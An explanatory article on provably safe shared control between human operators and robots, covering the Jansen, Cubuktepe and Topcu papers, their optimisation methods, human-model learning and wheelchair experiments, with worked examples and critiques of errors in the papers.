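# Provably safe shared control between humans and robots: the work of Nils Jansen, Murat Cubuktepe and Ufuk Topcu

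## What problem does provably safe shared control solve?

In shared control, a person and a piece of software both issue commands to one robot, which acts on a combination of the two. Its uses include powered wheelchairs, remotely operated robots and surveillance drones. The software is meant to help when the person misjudges the situation or when the interface misreads what the person wants, which can easily happen with a brain-computer interface (a device that turns brain signals into commands). But checking the software alone doesn't show that the robot is safe, because the robot follows neither the person nor the software exactly. Nils Jansen, Murat Cubuktepe and Ufuk Topcu developed a way to generate the software so that the combined commands provably keep the robot within stated limits on risk and cost, while staying as close as possible to what the person would have done.

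Jansen, Cubuktepe and Topcu (2016), in *Synthesis of Shared Control Protocols with Provable Safety and Performance Guarantees*, use the example of a wheelchair user who wants to get from the lower left corner of a room to an exit at the upper right. A robot vacuum cleaner moves around the room at random. The software's designers have evidence, gathered beforehand, of how likely the cleaner is to move in each direction, but the user does not know these probabilities or could not make sense of them. The user's obvious route ignores the cleaner and carries a high risk of collision. The software can compute a safe route, but it differs greatly from the user's. A compromise between the two routes is still safe enough. The authors call the software the autonomy protocol, the person at the controls the operator, and the mixing of their commands blending.

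All three authors were at the University of Texas at Austin when they wrote this paper, which they presented at the American Control Conference in 2017. Topcu had arrived in 2015 as an assistant professor of aerospace engineering, and Cubuktepe began his doctorate there the same year. Jansen, a computer scientist, later moved to Radboud University in Nijmegen. Mohammed Alshiekh joined them as a fourth author for the sequel. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2019) addresses the same problem with a different method. *IEEE Transactions on Automatic Control* accepted a shorter version under the same title (Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues, 2020) and printed it in volume 66, number 7, in July 2021. IEEE CSS's *Publications Content Digest* (2021) lists it among the technical notes.

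### Earlier work

Researchers had blended commands before, and others had given formal guarantees for robots with human operators, mostly by means other than blending.

The main reference on blending is the work of Anca Dragan and Siddhartha Srinivasa. In *Formalizing Assistive Teleoperation* (2012), they split assistance into predicting what the user is trying to do and arbitrating between that prediction and the user's own input. They proposed that the robot's confidence in its prediction should govern the arbitration. After a user study, they concluded in *A Policy Blending Formalism for Shared Control* (2013) that arbitration should also depend on the robot's confidence in the user and on who the user is. Such studies measure how well assistance works and what people like, but they do not prove an upper bound on the probability of a crash, which Jansen and his co-authors set out to provide.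 In the journal version, Cubuktepe and colleagues state that no existing blending approach offered formal guarantees of correctness beyond statistical confidence bounds.

That statement is somewhat too broad. *Human-in-the-Loop Mixed-Initiative Control under Temporal Tasks* (2018) describes a robot controller that adds the operator's continuous input to its own and keeps the robot safe at all times despite possible human errors. Jansen and his co-authors instead average the probabilities of discrete actions, so the claim of novelty still holds if it is limited to blending in probabilistic models.

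The alternative to blending is to switch authority, so that at any moment either the operator or the software is in charge. Formal guarantees did exist for switching, based on temporal logic, a formal language for requirements about the order of events, such as "never enter this zone" or "visit A, then B". Li and colleagues studied an advisory controller that determines when a human should take over from an automatic system, while leaving the human enough time to respond. In *Pareto efficiency in synthesizing shared autonomy policies with temporal logic constraints*, Fu and Topcu (2014) weighed the performance of a switching system against the operator's workload. In 2016 they published a journal article on switching that ensures such requirements are met.

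Cubuktepe and colleagues object to switching because people usually prefer to keep as much control as they can and may be less satisfied when control switches. They cite a 2012 study by Dae-Jin Kim and colleagues of people with spinal cord injuries who used an assistive robot. This evidence fits the wheelchair example well, but drone pilots may not feel the same way. Formally, switching is a special case of blending in which one side gets all the weight, so a method for blending can cover both.

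Topcu had also worked on modelling human operators mathematically. He co-wrote *Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015), which describes an accident with a Global Hawk drone. The operator commanded a taxiing speed of 6 knots, but the mission software accelerated the aircraft to 155 and it ran off the runway. In the paper's own scenario, a drone patrols a road network with six waypoints and does most of the piloting. The operator steers the sensor, decides how many times the drone circles each waypoint, and can choose the next road at three checkpoints. The operator's behaviour varies with proficiency, workload and fatigue. Feng and colleagues call this operator model hypothetical because they derived it from general trends in human-factors research. They could then compute the best flight plan for a given operator.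 They also built a version as a two-player game, in which the flight plan has to succeed whatever the operator chooses. A journal article, *Synthesis of Human-in-the-Loop Control Protocols for Autonomous Systems* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2016), followed. In this work the operator and the drone make separate decisions, whereas the user and the wheelchair jointly determine every move.

The blending papers belong to a larger programme, which Topcu describes in the abstract of *Provably Correct Shared Control for Human-Embedded Autonomous Systems*, a project that the US National Science Foundation funded from April 2017 to March 2024. Its three lines of research are what correctness means when a human is part of the system, how to generate shared control software automatically from formal requirements, and how to allow for interfaces of limited precision and bandwidth. The journal paper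 acknowledges this grant. When UT Austin (2017) announced the award, it mentioned flying a drone and controlling a wheelchair by brainwaves as possible uses. It said the goal was to prove mathematically that such systems meet their specifications, so that engineers can deploy them with minimal hardware testing.

Jansen places work of this type within AI safety. The slides of his May 2020 talk, *AI Safety via Formal Verification* (Jansen, 2020), present "a restricted view" of the field, using the example of a taxi that must fetch a passenger and refuel on the way while avoiding pedestrians and cyclists who move at random. Safety there means satisfying a formal requirement on a mathematical model of the taxi and its surroundings, and good performance means a low expected cost. The shared control problem also involves a mathematical model, a formal safety requirement and a measure of performance.

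### Models, strategies and specifications

The model is a Markov decision process, or MDP. It has a finite set of states, including an initial state, and a finite set of actions. For each state s and action α, it gives the probability P(s, α, s′) of moving to each next state s′. In the wheelchair example, a state records the positions of the wheelchair and the vacuum cleaner, an action is a direction of travel, and the probabilities come from the cleaner's random movements. The MDP does not specify which action the robot takes.

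A strategy σ fills that gap by giving, for each state s, the probability σ(s, α) of choosing each action α. The strategies in these papers depend only on the current state, not on the path that led there. They are randomised partly because an operator may be tired or unsure, or the interface may misread a command, so the same situation does not always produce the same input. Blending also requires randomisation. If the operator commands "up" and the autonomy protocol commands "right", no average of the two is an available command, but a strategy can choose each with probability 1/2.

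With a strategy in place only chance remains, and the MDP becomes a Markov chain, a model with states and probabilities but no choices. This is the induced Markov chain. Its probability of moving from s to s′ is the average over the actions, weighted by how often the strategy picks each one:

Pσ(s, s′) = Σα σ(s, α) · P(s, α, s′)

Specifications express the requirements on the robot's behaviour, and the two most important kinds here are safety and performance specifications. A safety specification, P≤λ(◇T), requires the probability of ever reaching a set T of bad states, such as collisions, to be at most λ. The diamond means "eventually". A performance specification, E≤κ(◇G), requires the expected cost of reaching a set G of goal states to be at most κ, where every action has a cost of zero or more. The wheelchair example uses a variant of the safety specification, which requires the probability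 of reaching the exit without crashing to be at least a given value.

Shared control is a synthesis problem, which means finding one strategy that meets the specification for a given model. Verification, in the strict sense, means checking whether every possible strategy meets it. Almost no wheelchair would pass that check, since some strategy steers it into the cleaner.

### An example with five states

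Jansen and colleagues illustrate these definitions with a model small enough to work through by hand. The robot starts in state s0, and s2 is the bad state. Once the robot reaches s2, s3 or s4 it stays there. The other two states each offer two actions:

| State | Action | Towards s2 | Away from s2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| s0 | a | to s1 with probability 0.6 | to s3 with probability 0.4 |
| s0 | b | to s1 with probability 0.4 | to s3 with probability 0.6 |
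| s1 | c | to s2 with probability 0.6 | to s4 with probability 0.4 |
| s1 | d | to s2 with probability 0.4 | to s4 with probability 0.6 |

Suppose a strategy chooses a in s0 with probability p, and c in s1 with the same probability. The robot then moves from s0 to s1 with probability 0.6p + 0.4(1 − p), which is 0.4 + 0.2p. The step from s1 to s2 has the same probability. The robot has to take both steps to reach s2, so it gets there with probability (0.4 + 0.2p)².

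Suppose the safety specification limits this probability to 0.21. A strategy that always chooses a and c (p = 1) reaches s2 with probability 0.36, and one that tosses a fair coin in each state (p = 0.5) reaches it with probability 0.25, so both exceed the limit. Always choosing b and d (p = 0) gives 0.16, the lowest value possible in this model. Any strategy with p up to about 0.29 meets the limit.

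If the operator is the coin-tosser, an autonomy protocol that took over completely and always chose b and d would be safe, but it would change the probability of every action by 0.5, which is more than the specification requires. Lowering p from 0.5 to about 0.29 is enough. This is a change of roughly 0.21, which matches the limit of 0.21 only by coincidence. The journal version uses the same model but reverses the requirement. There, s2 is a target that the robot should reach with probability at least 0.30, and always choosing a and c becomes a correct strategy.

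### The problem statement

The general problem has the same shape. It starts from an MDP of the robot and its surroundings, a list of specifications, and a human strategy σh, which represents the operator's typical behaviour and which the authors estimate from recorded commands. The human strategy violates at least one specification, since otherwise the operator would need no help. There is also a blending function b. In each state it gives the operator a weight between 0 and 1, and the autonomy protocol's own strategy, σa, gets the rest. The task is to choose σa so that the resulting blended strategy σha meets all the specifications and, among the strategies that do so, has the smallest possible value of

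max |σh(s, α) − σha(s, α)|

where the maximum runs over all states s and actions α. This quantity is the maximal deviation. If it is 0.1, then in no state does the probability of any action shift by more than 0.1. The measure is strict in one respect, because a state that the robot hardly ever visits counts as much as the one it starts in. In another respect it is lenient: small shifts in many successive states can add up to a noticeably different route. It is a stand-in for the operator's sense of being in control, and a convenient one to compute with.

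"Provable" here refers to a bound on a probability. With p = 0.29, the five-state robot meets its specification and still ends up in the bad state in about one run out of five. A designer who wants a lower risk can reduce the bound λ, but below 0.16 no strategy satisfies the specification, however much weight the autonomy protocol gets.

The bound also applies to the model, not the actual system. Wongpiromsarn, Ghasemi and colleagues (2023), including Cubuktepe and Topcu, note this limitation of formal methods in general in their survey *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems*. If the vacuum cleaner's probabilities in the wheelchair model are wrong, the calculated risk is wrong too. Jansen and colleagues also state explicitly that their guarantees assume the user behaves according to the human strategy obtained beforehand.

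## How is the assistant computed?

### Blending probabilities instead of commands

In each state, the blended strategy is a weighted average of the human strategy and the autonomy strategy:

σha(s, α) = b(s) · σh(s, α) + (1 − b(s)) · σa(s, α)

The weight b(s) expresses how much the designer trusts the operator in state s. In the wheelchair example, the operator might get a weight of 0.1 in cells where a collision with the vacuum cleaner is likely, and a much higher one elsewhere. Jansen and colleagues make the weight depend only on the current state, though they mention that it could also depend on the history of the run.

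The operator issues one command at a time, not a probability for each direction, so the software in effect tosses a weighted coin to decide whether to execute that command or an action drawn at random from the autonomy strategy. Suppose that b(s) = 0.5, the operator commands "up", and the autonomy strategy chooses "up" with probability 0.2 and "right" with probability 0.8. The wheelchair then moves up with probability 0.5 + 0.5 · 0.2 = 0.6 and right with probability 0.4. If the operator's commands follow σh over many visits to the state, the executed actions follow σha. The software does all the slow computation beforehand, and the blending takes almost no time.

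Researchers have long known that blending can turn two safe commands into an unsafe one. Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, considers the usual form of linear blending, which averages the commands themselves, such as two joystick deflections. If the operator steers left of an obstacle and the software steers right, both paths are safe, but their average can lead straight into the obstacle. *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) adds that it can be very hard to predict when this will happen.

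Guler, Pompetzki and colleagues (2026) still address this problem in *A Safety-Aware Shared Autonomy Framework with BarrierIK Using Control Barrier Functions*. They blend the positions that the operator and the software propose for a robot arm by averaging them, then pass the result through a filter that adjusts the arm's joints to keep it clear of obstacles. Ten people tried the system in virtual reality. Blending without the filter tended to cause more collisions than no blending, and adding the filter reduced them. The fewest collisions occurred with the filter and no blending, though the sample was too small for firm conclusions.

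Jansen and his co-authors avoid the averaging problem by mixing probabilities. An equal mixture of "left" and "right" sends the robot each way half the time, but never straight ahead. Two safe strategies can still produce an unsafe mixture, because the robot draws a new action at every step. A wheelchair that has started to pass the cleaner on the left may turn back to the right, and spend longer in front of the cleaner than either strategy would allow. The method therefore applies the specification to the mixture σha itself. The calculation covers the Markov chain that the mixture induces, with all its changes of direction, whereas the filter of Guler and colleagues corrects one step at a time.

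Trautman also objects that in linear blending, the software plans independently of the operator and the averaging comes only afterwards. This objection does not apply here either, because σa is calculated from σh and b.

### The nonlinear program

In the 2017 paper, Jansen and colleagues first write the whole problem as an optimisation program. For a single safety specification P≤λ(◇T), it has four kinds of unknowns. For every state and action there are the two probabilities σa(s, α) and σha(s, α), and a perturbation δ(s, α) between −1 and 1. For every state there is also a risk r(s), the probability of reaching the bad set T from s under the blended strategy. The program minimises the largest absolute value of δ(s, α) subject to these constraints:

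- The risk in the initial state is at most λ. This is the specification.
- r(s) = 1 for every state in T, because the robot is already in a bad state.
- In every state, the probabilities in σa add up to 1, and so do those in σha.
- σha(s, α) = σh(s, α) + δ(s, α), and the perturbations in each state add up to 0. Whatever probability one action gains, the others lose.
- σha, σh and σa satisfy the blending formula.
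- r(s) = Σα σha(s, α) · Σs′ P(s, α, s′) · r(s′). The risk in a state is the average of the risks in the possible next states.

Jansen and colleagues prove that every optimal solution of this program solves the shared control problem, and that the program misses no solution. Its size is moderate, since the number of constraints grows in proportion to the number of state-action pairs. The last constraint makes the program hard to solve because it multiplies unknown probabilities σha(s, α) by unknown risks r(s′).

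Such products can make the set of solutions non-convex, as the five-state model shows. If the strategy chooses a in s0 with probability p, the risk in s0 is (0.4 + 0.2p) · r(s1). Two valid combinations are p = 0 with r(s1) = 0.4, which gives a risk of 0.16 in s0, and p = 1 with r(s1) = 0.6, which gives 0.36. Halfway between them, p and r(s1) are both 0.5 and the average of the two risks is 0.26, but the equation gives 0.25. The midpoint of two solutions is therefore not always a solution, as it would be in a convex set. In a convex problem, a solution that is better than all its neighbours is the best overall, but in a non-convex problem a solver can stop at such a solution even though a better one exists elsewhere. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2017), in *Sequential Convex Programming for the Efficient Verification of Parametric MDPs*, discuss a closely related program and point out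 that efficient methods for finding the global optimum exist for convex programs but not for this class. Jansen and colleagues found that their own nonlinear program was practical only for very small examples.

The five-state model is small enough. With the coin-tosser from the previous section as the operator, the best blended strategy chooses a and c with probability 0.291 each, a maximal deviation of 0.209. Jansen and colleagues computed the autonomy strategy for three different weights, each time using the same weight in s0 and s1:

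| Operator's weight b | σa(a) | σha(a) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.29 |
| 0.1 | 0.27 | 0.29 |
| 0 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

The blended strategy is the same in all three cases, and the weight affects only how extreme the autonomy strategy has to be. If the operator has half the weight and chooses *a* with probability 0.5, the autonomy strategy must almost never choose *a* to bring the average down to 0.29. When the operator's weight reaches about 0.58, the autonomy strategy never chooses *a*, and above that weight the problem has no solution.

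For such cases Jansen and colleagues propose "generalized blending", in which b becomes another unknown. In the example they looked for the highest weight that still permits a solution and found 0.582. From the result, the designer can see where the operator needs more help than the original weights allowed. If even this program has no solution, no strategy meets the specifications, because with b = 0 the autonomy protocol could have chosen any strategy.

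The program can accommodate further specifications, each with its own set of unknowns. For a limit on expected cost, these are the expected costs c(s) of reaching the goal from each state. Jansen and colleagues state that the program becomes linear if all specifications are of this kind. This is a mistake. The standard equation, which Cubuktepe and colleagues use in their paper on sequential convex programming, is

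c(s) = Σα σ(s, α) · (C(s, α) + Σs′ P(s, α, s′) · c(s′))

where C(s, α) is the immediate cost of the action. The strategy still multiplies the unknown costs c(s′), just as it multiplied the unknown risks. In the shared control paper a misplaced bracket leaves the strategy multiplying only the immediate cost. The product of unknowns disappears, but the future cost now enters in full for every available action, however rarely the strategy chooses it. The slip does not affect the paper's experiments, in which the specification is a probability of reaching the target without a crash.

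### Repairing the Markov chain

For larger models, Jansen and colleagues avoid the products by computing the risks first and the strategy afterwards. The first step adapts a method for repairing faulty probabilistic models, which Jansen helped develop with Pathak, Ábrahám and colleagues in *A Greedy Approach for the Efficient Repair of Stochastic Models*.

The repair starts from the Markov chain that the human strategy induces. A program called a model checker calculates the risk in every state. The algorithm then selects a state and moves some probability from its more dangerous next states to its less dangerous ones. Pathak and colleagues look for a suitable state along the most probable path to the bad state. They prefer to begin near the end of the path, because a change there alters the risks in earlier states and, if made later, could undo repairs to them. The model checker then recalculates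 the risks, and the algorithm repeats these steps until the risk in the initial state is within the limit. Each repair lowers the risk in at least one state and raises it in none. The method is greedy, meaning that it makes one improvement at a time without planning ahead, and it does not guarantee the best overall result.

A repaired chain is useful only if some strategy can produce it. Jansen and colleagues therefore keep every transition probability between the lowest and the highest value that any action gives. They then replace the unknown risks r(s) in the nonlinear program with the numbers from the model checker. Each product of two unknowns becomes a product of a number and an unknown, so the program becomes linear. Linear programs are convex, and solvers can handle very large ones.

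Jansen and colleagues show that the resulting strategy meets the specification, but its maximal deviation from the operator's strategy may not be the smallest possible. The linear program considers only strategies with exactly the risks that the repair produced, and a strategy closer to the operator's may have different risks.

The five-state model shows how large the difference can be. Suppose the repair changes only s1, the last state before the bad one. The coin-tosser reaches s1 with probability 0.5, so the risk there has to fall from 0.5 to 0.42 to bring the total down to 0.21. To achieve this, the strategy has to choose c with probability 0.1 instead of 0.5. The repaired strategy meets the specification, but its maximal deviation is 0.4, almost twice the optimum of 0.209.

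The same case contradicts another remark in the paper, that capping the changes to the chain also caps the deviation from the human strategy. The transition probability changes by only 0.08, while the probability of choosing c changes by 0.4. To limit the deviation, the cap would have to apply to the action probabilities.

### Occupancy measures

In the journal version, Cubuktepe and colleagues replace the greedy repair with a method that finds the smallest deviation. They use a standard technique for MDPs, which describes a strategy by its occupancy measure. This is the expected number of times, x(s, α), that the robot takes action α in state s during a run. The coin-tosser visits s0 exactly once, so x(s0, a) and x(s0, b) are both 0.5. Half of the runs continue to s1, so x(s1, c) and x(s1, d) are both 0.25. Dividing by the total for the state gives back the strategy:

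σha(s, α) = x(s, α) / Σα′ x(s, α′)

The numbers have to be consistent with each other, because the robot must leave a state as often as it arrives there. The initial state gets one extra arrival for the start of the run. In the five-state model, these flow constraints are

x(s0, a) + x(s0, b) = 1

x(s1, c) + x(s1, d) = 0.6 · x(s0, a) + 0.4 · x(s0, b)

x(s2) = 0.6 · x(s1, c) + 0.4 · x(s1, d)

The last line describes the bad state. The robot can enter it only once, so the expected number of arrivals, x(s2), equals the probability of ever reaching it. The safety specification becomes x(s2) ≤ 0.21.

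All of these constraints are linear. The product that made the 2017 program difficult is now represented by a single unknown, x(s1, c), which is the probability of reaching s1 times the probability of choosing c there.

The maximal deviation needs one more constraint. No probability in the blended strategy may differ from the operator's by more than δ, which is now one number for the whole model. Substituting the formula for σha and multiplying both sides by the total for the state gives

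|x(s, α) − σh(s, α) · Σα′ x(s, α′)| ≤ δ · Σα′ x(s, α′)

for every state and action. (The printed version has the wrong index on σh. The form above follows from the definitions.) In a state that the blended strategy never reaches, both sides are zero and the strategy there can simply copy the operator's.

### Finding the smallest deviation by bisection

The right-hand side of the deviation constraint still multiplies two unknowns, δ and the total number of visits. Because δ is a single number, the algorithm can try different values for it. With δ fixed, the absolute value splits into two linear inequalities, and a linear program can determine whether any strategy within that distance of the operator's meets the specification. If one does, it also lies within every larger distance. Problems with this structure, where the solutions for each fixed value of the objective form a convex set, are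 called quasiconvex.

The algorithm therefore searches by bisection. It starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and tests the midpoint. If a solution exists, the smallest deviation lies in the lower half, and otherwise in the upper half. In the five-state model, the lowest risk achievable with a deviation of at most δ is (0.5 − 0.2δ)² as long as δ is no greater than 0.5, so the steps are easy to check by hand:

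| δ tested | Lowest risk | Within 0.21? | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.160 | yes | 0 to 0.5 |
| 0.25 | 0.203 | yes | 0 to 0.25 |
| 0.125 | 0.226 | no | 0.125 to 0.25 |
| 0.1875 | 0.214 | no | 0.1875 to 0.25 |
| 0.21875 | 0.208 | yes | 0.1875 to 0.21875 |
| 0.203125 | 0.211 | no | 0.203125 to 0.21875 |

The interval closes in on 0.209, the value that the nonlinear program gave.

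Cubuktepe and colleagues prove that the resulting strategy meets the specification and has the smallest possible maximal deviation, up to a tolerance ε that the designer chooses. The tolerance applies only to the deviation, since the algorithm always keeps a strategy that passed the test. The search takes log₂(1/ε) steps, rounded up, which is 7 steps for a tolerance of 0.01 and 10 for 0.001. Each step takes time polynomial in the size of the MDP. For the greedy repair, the number of rounds is not known in advance.

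Extra specifications cost little. A second requirement to reach some set of states with at least a given probability adds one linear constraint on the arrivals there. A limit κ on expected cost adds another:

Σs Σα C(s, α) · x(s, α) ≤ κ

where the sum covers the states before the goal. Requirements about the order of events take more work. In the preprint, Cubuktepe and colleagues extend each state with a record of the progress so far, such as which region a drone visited last. "Visit A, then B" then becomes a requirement to reach certain extended states, and the same program applies to the larger model.

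Because the solver minimises only the largest shift, it may change the operator's probabilities by up to δ even in states that need no correction. Cubuktepe and colleagues mention the alternative of minimising the largest difference between the occupancy measures of the two strategies. This keeps the blended strategy closer to the operator's in states the robot visits often and allows larger changes in states it rarely visits. The operator's occupancy measure is a list of known numbers, so this version would be linear from the start and would need no bisection.

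### Recovering the autonomy strategy

The bisection produces the blended strategy, but the software has to follow the autonomy strategy. Cubuktepe and colleagues calculate it afterwards by solving the blending formula for σa:

σa(s, α) = (σha(s, α) − b(s) · σh(s, α)) / (1 − b(s))

The journal program does not ensure that the result is a probability. In the five-state model with b = 0.9, the formula gives σa(a) = (0.291 − 0.45) / 0.1, or about −1.6. The blended strategy is still safe and as close as possible to the operator's, but no autonomy protocol can produce it with that weight. The 2017 program does not have this problem, because it includes σa as an unknown between 0 and 1. In their experiments, Cubuktepe and colleagues give the operator less weight in states where the human strategy is less likely to succeed, which makes negative values less likely but does not rule them out.

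The missing condition is σha(s, α) ≥ b(s) · σh(s, α). The operator's share of the blend already gives action α a probability of b(s) · σh(s, α), and the autonomy protocol can add to that but cannot take anything away. In terms of occupancy measures, the condition is

x(s, α) ≥ b(s) · σh(s, α) · Σα′ x(s, α′)

Neither paper contains this constraint, but it follows from their formulas. The constraint is linear because b and σh are known, so the bisection works as before. It can increase the smallest achievable deviation, and it makes the problem unsolvable if the operator's weight is too high. A designer could instead keep the blended strategy and reduce the weight until b(s) is no greater than σha(s, α) / σh(s, α) for every action the operator uses. In the example, the highest weight allowed is 0.291 / 0.5, or 0.582, as Jansen and colleagues found with generalised blending.

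## Where does the model of the human come from, and what did the experiments show?

Both the greedy repair and the bisection start from the human strategy σh. No operator could write this strategy down, because even the smallest wheelchair model in the experiments has 2,304 states with four actions each, and Jansen and colleagues add that people may not understand probabilities or costs well. They therefore let people steer in a simulation, record the commands and estimate a strategy from them. The same operator can turn left at some spot in one run and right in the next because of fatigue, doubt or a misread command, so they treat the recordings as one outcome of an underlying randomised strategy.

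### Learning a strategy from recorded commands

Counting how often the operator chose each action in each state would not be enough, because a few hundred commands leave most of the 2,304 states without any data. The authors instead use maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, which estimates what the operator seems to care about and predicts commands in all states from that. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, developed the method to model how taxi drivers choose their routes. It works as follows:

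1. A few numbers, called features, describe each state. For the wheelchair they include the distances to the obstacle and the goal. For the drone they are the distances to the nearest restricted zone, the enemy aircraft and the target region.
2. Each feature has an unknown weight. The cost of a state is the weighted sum of its features, and the cost of a path is the sum over its states.
3. The probability of a path is proportional to exp(−cost). Paths with equal costs are equally likely, and more expensive paths are exponentially rarer.
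4. Starting with a guess at the weights, the algorithm works backwards from the end of the paths and adds up exp(−cost) over all the ways to continue after each action. An action's share of the total in its state is its probability.
5. The algorithm then works forwards from the initial state to calculate how often this strategy visits each state, which gives the average total of each feature per path.
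6. It compares these averages with those of the recorded paths. If the predicted paths spend more time near the obstacle than the operator did, it raises the cost of being near the obstacle.

The algorithm repeats the last three steps until the averages match. The action probabilities from the final round are the human strategy.

The method gets its name from the formula in step 3. Many distributions over paths have the same feature averages as the recordings, and the exponential formula gives the one with the highest entropy. This distribution is as spread out as the averages allow, so it adds no preferences beyond them. Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the randomness also models human error, since even a poor command has some probability.

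A simplified example shows that the method can find the difference in cost between two routes without determining the weights behind it. Suppose there are only two routes to the exit. The direct route takes 14 steps, 3 of them next to the vacuum cleaner, and the detour takes 18 steps, none of them next to it. If the operator takes the direct route in three runs out of four, the detour must cost ln 3, or about 1.10, more than the direct route. One solution is a cost of 0.275 per step and nothing for being near the cleaner. Another is 1.025 per step and an extra 1 for each step near the cleaner. Both fit the recordings equally well, but they lead to different predictions elsewhere. If the detour were only 2 steps longer than the direct route, the operator would take the direct route 63% of the time according to the first set of weights and 28% according to the second. Recordings from more varied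 situations would be needed to tell them apart.

### Where the learning method fits badly

Ziebart and colleagues tested their method on more than 100,000 miles of driving by 25 taxi drivers in and around Pittsburgh. The model's most likely route shared 79% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72% for the route with the shortest expected travel time. But in their road network, each action has only one possible outcome. For random outcomes, they offer only an approximation, which assumes that the randomness has a limited effect on behaviour.

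Gleave and Toyer show that the 2008 version implies that the human favors risk. In their example, a safe route reaches a goal worth 1 in two steps, while a shortcut reaches it half the time and otherwise leads to a loss of 100. If later rewards count as much as earlier ones, the 2008 version gives the shortcut a probability of one third. A later version, based on causal entropy, makes that probability almost zero. Both shared control papers cite the 2008 version for their learning method, although their wheelchair does not always move as commanded. It goes in the commanded direction with probability 0.7 and veers to each side with probability 0.15. The fitted weights can partly make up for the error, but probably less well in states that the operator rarely visited.

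The method also assumes that the operator plans with the true probabilities in the model. But in the wheelchair example, the user does not know how the cleaner moves. If a participant passes close to the cleaner because they misjudge where it will go, the algorithm can fit this behavior only by assigning a low penalty to being close.

Researchers disagree about how much such mismatches matter. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, conclude that a very mild error in the assumed link between preferences and behaviour can cause very large errors in the inferred rewards (a reward is a negative cost). Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, also construct small biases with this effect, but they find that under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error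 in the rewards grows only in proportion to the error in the human model. Shared control is less exposed to these errors because its safety proof uses the learned strategy and not the costs behind it. As in the example with two routes, wrong costs can still predict the right behaviour in states with plenty of recordings, and they do the most harm in states with none.

### How many commands are enough?

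Five people steered the wheelchair on a grid, trying to reach a target cell without sharing a cell with the moving obstacle. Three people, possibly including some of the same five, flew a surveillance mission in AMASE, a drone simulator from the US Air Force Research Laboratory. The researchers computed a separate strategy for each participant.

To determine how many samples they need, they use Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result about averages. Suppose that each of n independent trials either succeeds or fails, with the same unknown probability of success. The observed success rate then differs from that probability by ε or more with a probability of at most 2 · exp(−2nε²). Setting this to 0.01, for 99% confidence, gives

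n ≥ ln(2/0.01) / (2ε²)

The logarithm is about 5.298. For ε = 0.1, n must be at least 5.298 / 0.02, which rounds up to 265. The 2017 paper gives the same number, although Jansen and colleagues print the exponent without the square on ε. For ε = 0.05, n must be at least 5.298 / 0.005, which rounds up to 1,060, the number Cubuktepe and colleagues give in the journal. Halving the margin of error quadruples the number of samples. Both papers state how many samples the bound requires, but not how many commands each participant gave.

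The authors count each command as a sample and interpret ε as the error in the probability of meeting the specification. The inequality does not support this, because each command in a run depends on where the last one led, and only a whole run can succeed or fail at reaching the exit. The independent trials are therefore the runs. A run that crosses the 8×8 grid from corner to corner takes about 14 commands, so 1,060 commands amount to roughly 75 such runs. With 75 trials, the margin of error at 99% confidence is 0.19 instead of 0.05.

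Even that margin would apply to a success rate counted directly from the runs, whereas the authors calculate success from a learned strategy. Ziebart and colleagues mention a Hoeffding bound for their method, but it concerns feature averages over demonstrated paths. No such bound covers the error from using the wrong form of model. If an operator reacts to something missing from the features, such as the direction the cleaner last moved, more recordings only make the estimate of the wrong model more precise.

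The same formula appears in related work in which people supply a strategy but do not share control. Carr, Jansen and colleagues (2018), in *Human-in-the-Loop Synthesis for Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, had a person steer a simulated robot that could see only nearby obstacles, because computing a good strategy for such a robot is extremely hard. They turned the person's choices into a strategy, checked it with a model checker, and sent the person back to the situations where it did badly. They also arrived at 265 samples, but by dividing 1,060 by four, because they treated similar situations as equivalent. On a 4×4 grid, the probability of reaching the goal safely rose from 0.129 to 0.799 after three rounds. The robot then follows the strategy by itself, so a poor estimate of the person's habits can't invalidate the calculated risk. In shared control it can, because the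 person keeps issuing commands and the calculation depends on predicting them.

### The wheelchair

The main wheelchair experiment uses an 8×8 grid with one moving obstacle. The specification requires a probability of at least 0.7 that the wheelchair reaches the target without crashing. Both papers report results for one participant, whose learned strategy succeeds with probability 0.546.

In the 2017 paper, Jansen and colleagues repaired this strategy with the greedy method. The autonomy strategy succeeds with probability 0.906, which offsets the operator's riskier commands, and the blended strategy succeeds with probability 0.747. The greedy method seems to have changed more than it needed to, since the smallest change that meets the specification would normally bring the probability to 0.7.

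According to the text of that paper, the maximal deviation from the human strategy was 0.27, but its table of run times gives 0.15 for a model of the same size. The table covers several human strategies, so the two figures may come from different participants. In the journal paper, Cubuktepe and colleagues report 0.145 for the greedy method and 0.031 for their new method based on bisection. They also compared the two on larger grids:

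| Grid | States | Deviation, greedy | Deviation, new | Time, greedy (s) | Time, new (s) | Time for new method to match greedy (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8×8 | 2,304 | 0.145 | 0.031 | 14 | 31 | 8 |
| 12×12 | 14,400 | 0.339 | 0.050 | 251 | 452 | 91 |
| 20×20 | 40,000 | 0.373 | 0.048 | 913 | 1,682 | 336 |

A deviation of only 0.031 is enough for an improvement from 0.546 to at least 0.7 because small shifts in many states add up over a run. The greedy method changes the model one state at a time, which is probably why its largest change grows with the grid while the new method's stays near 0.05.

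The new method takes about twice as long to finish as the greedy method, but it finds a smaller deviation early on. On the largest grid, the bisection first tests a deviation of 0.5 and then one of 0.25. Both are feasible, so the second step already improves on the greedy method's 0.373. The method spends the remaining time narrowing the answer to 0.048. The run times may not be directly comparable, because the greedy times for the two smaller grids match those in the 2017 paper to the hundredth of a second. Cubuktepe and colleagues may have copied them instead of running both methods on the same computer.

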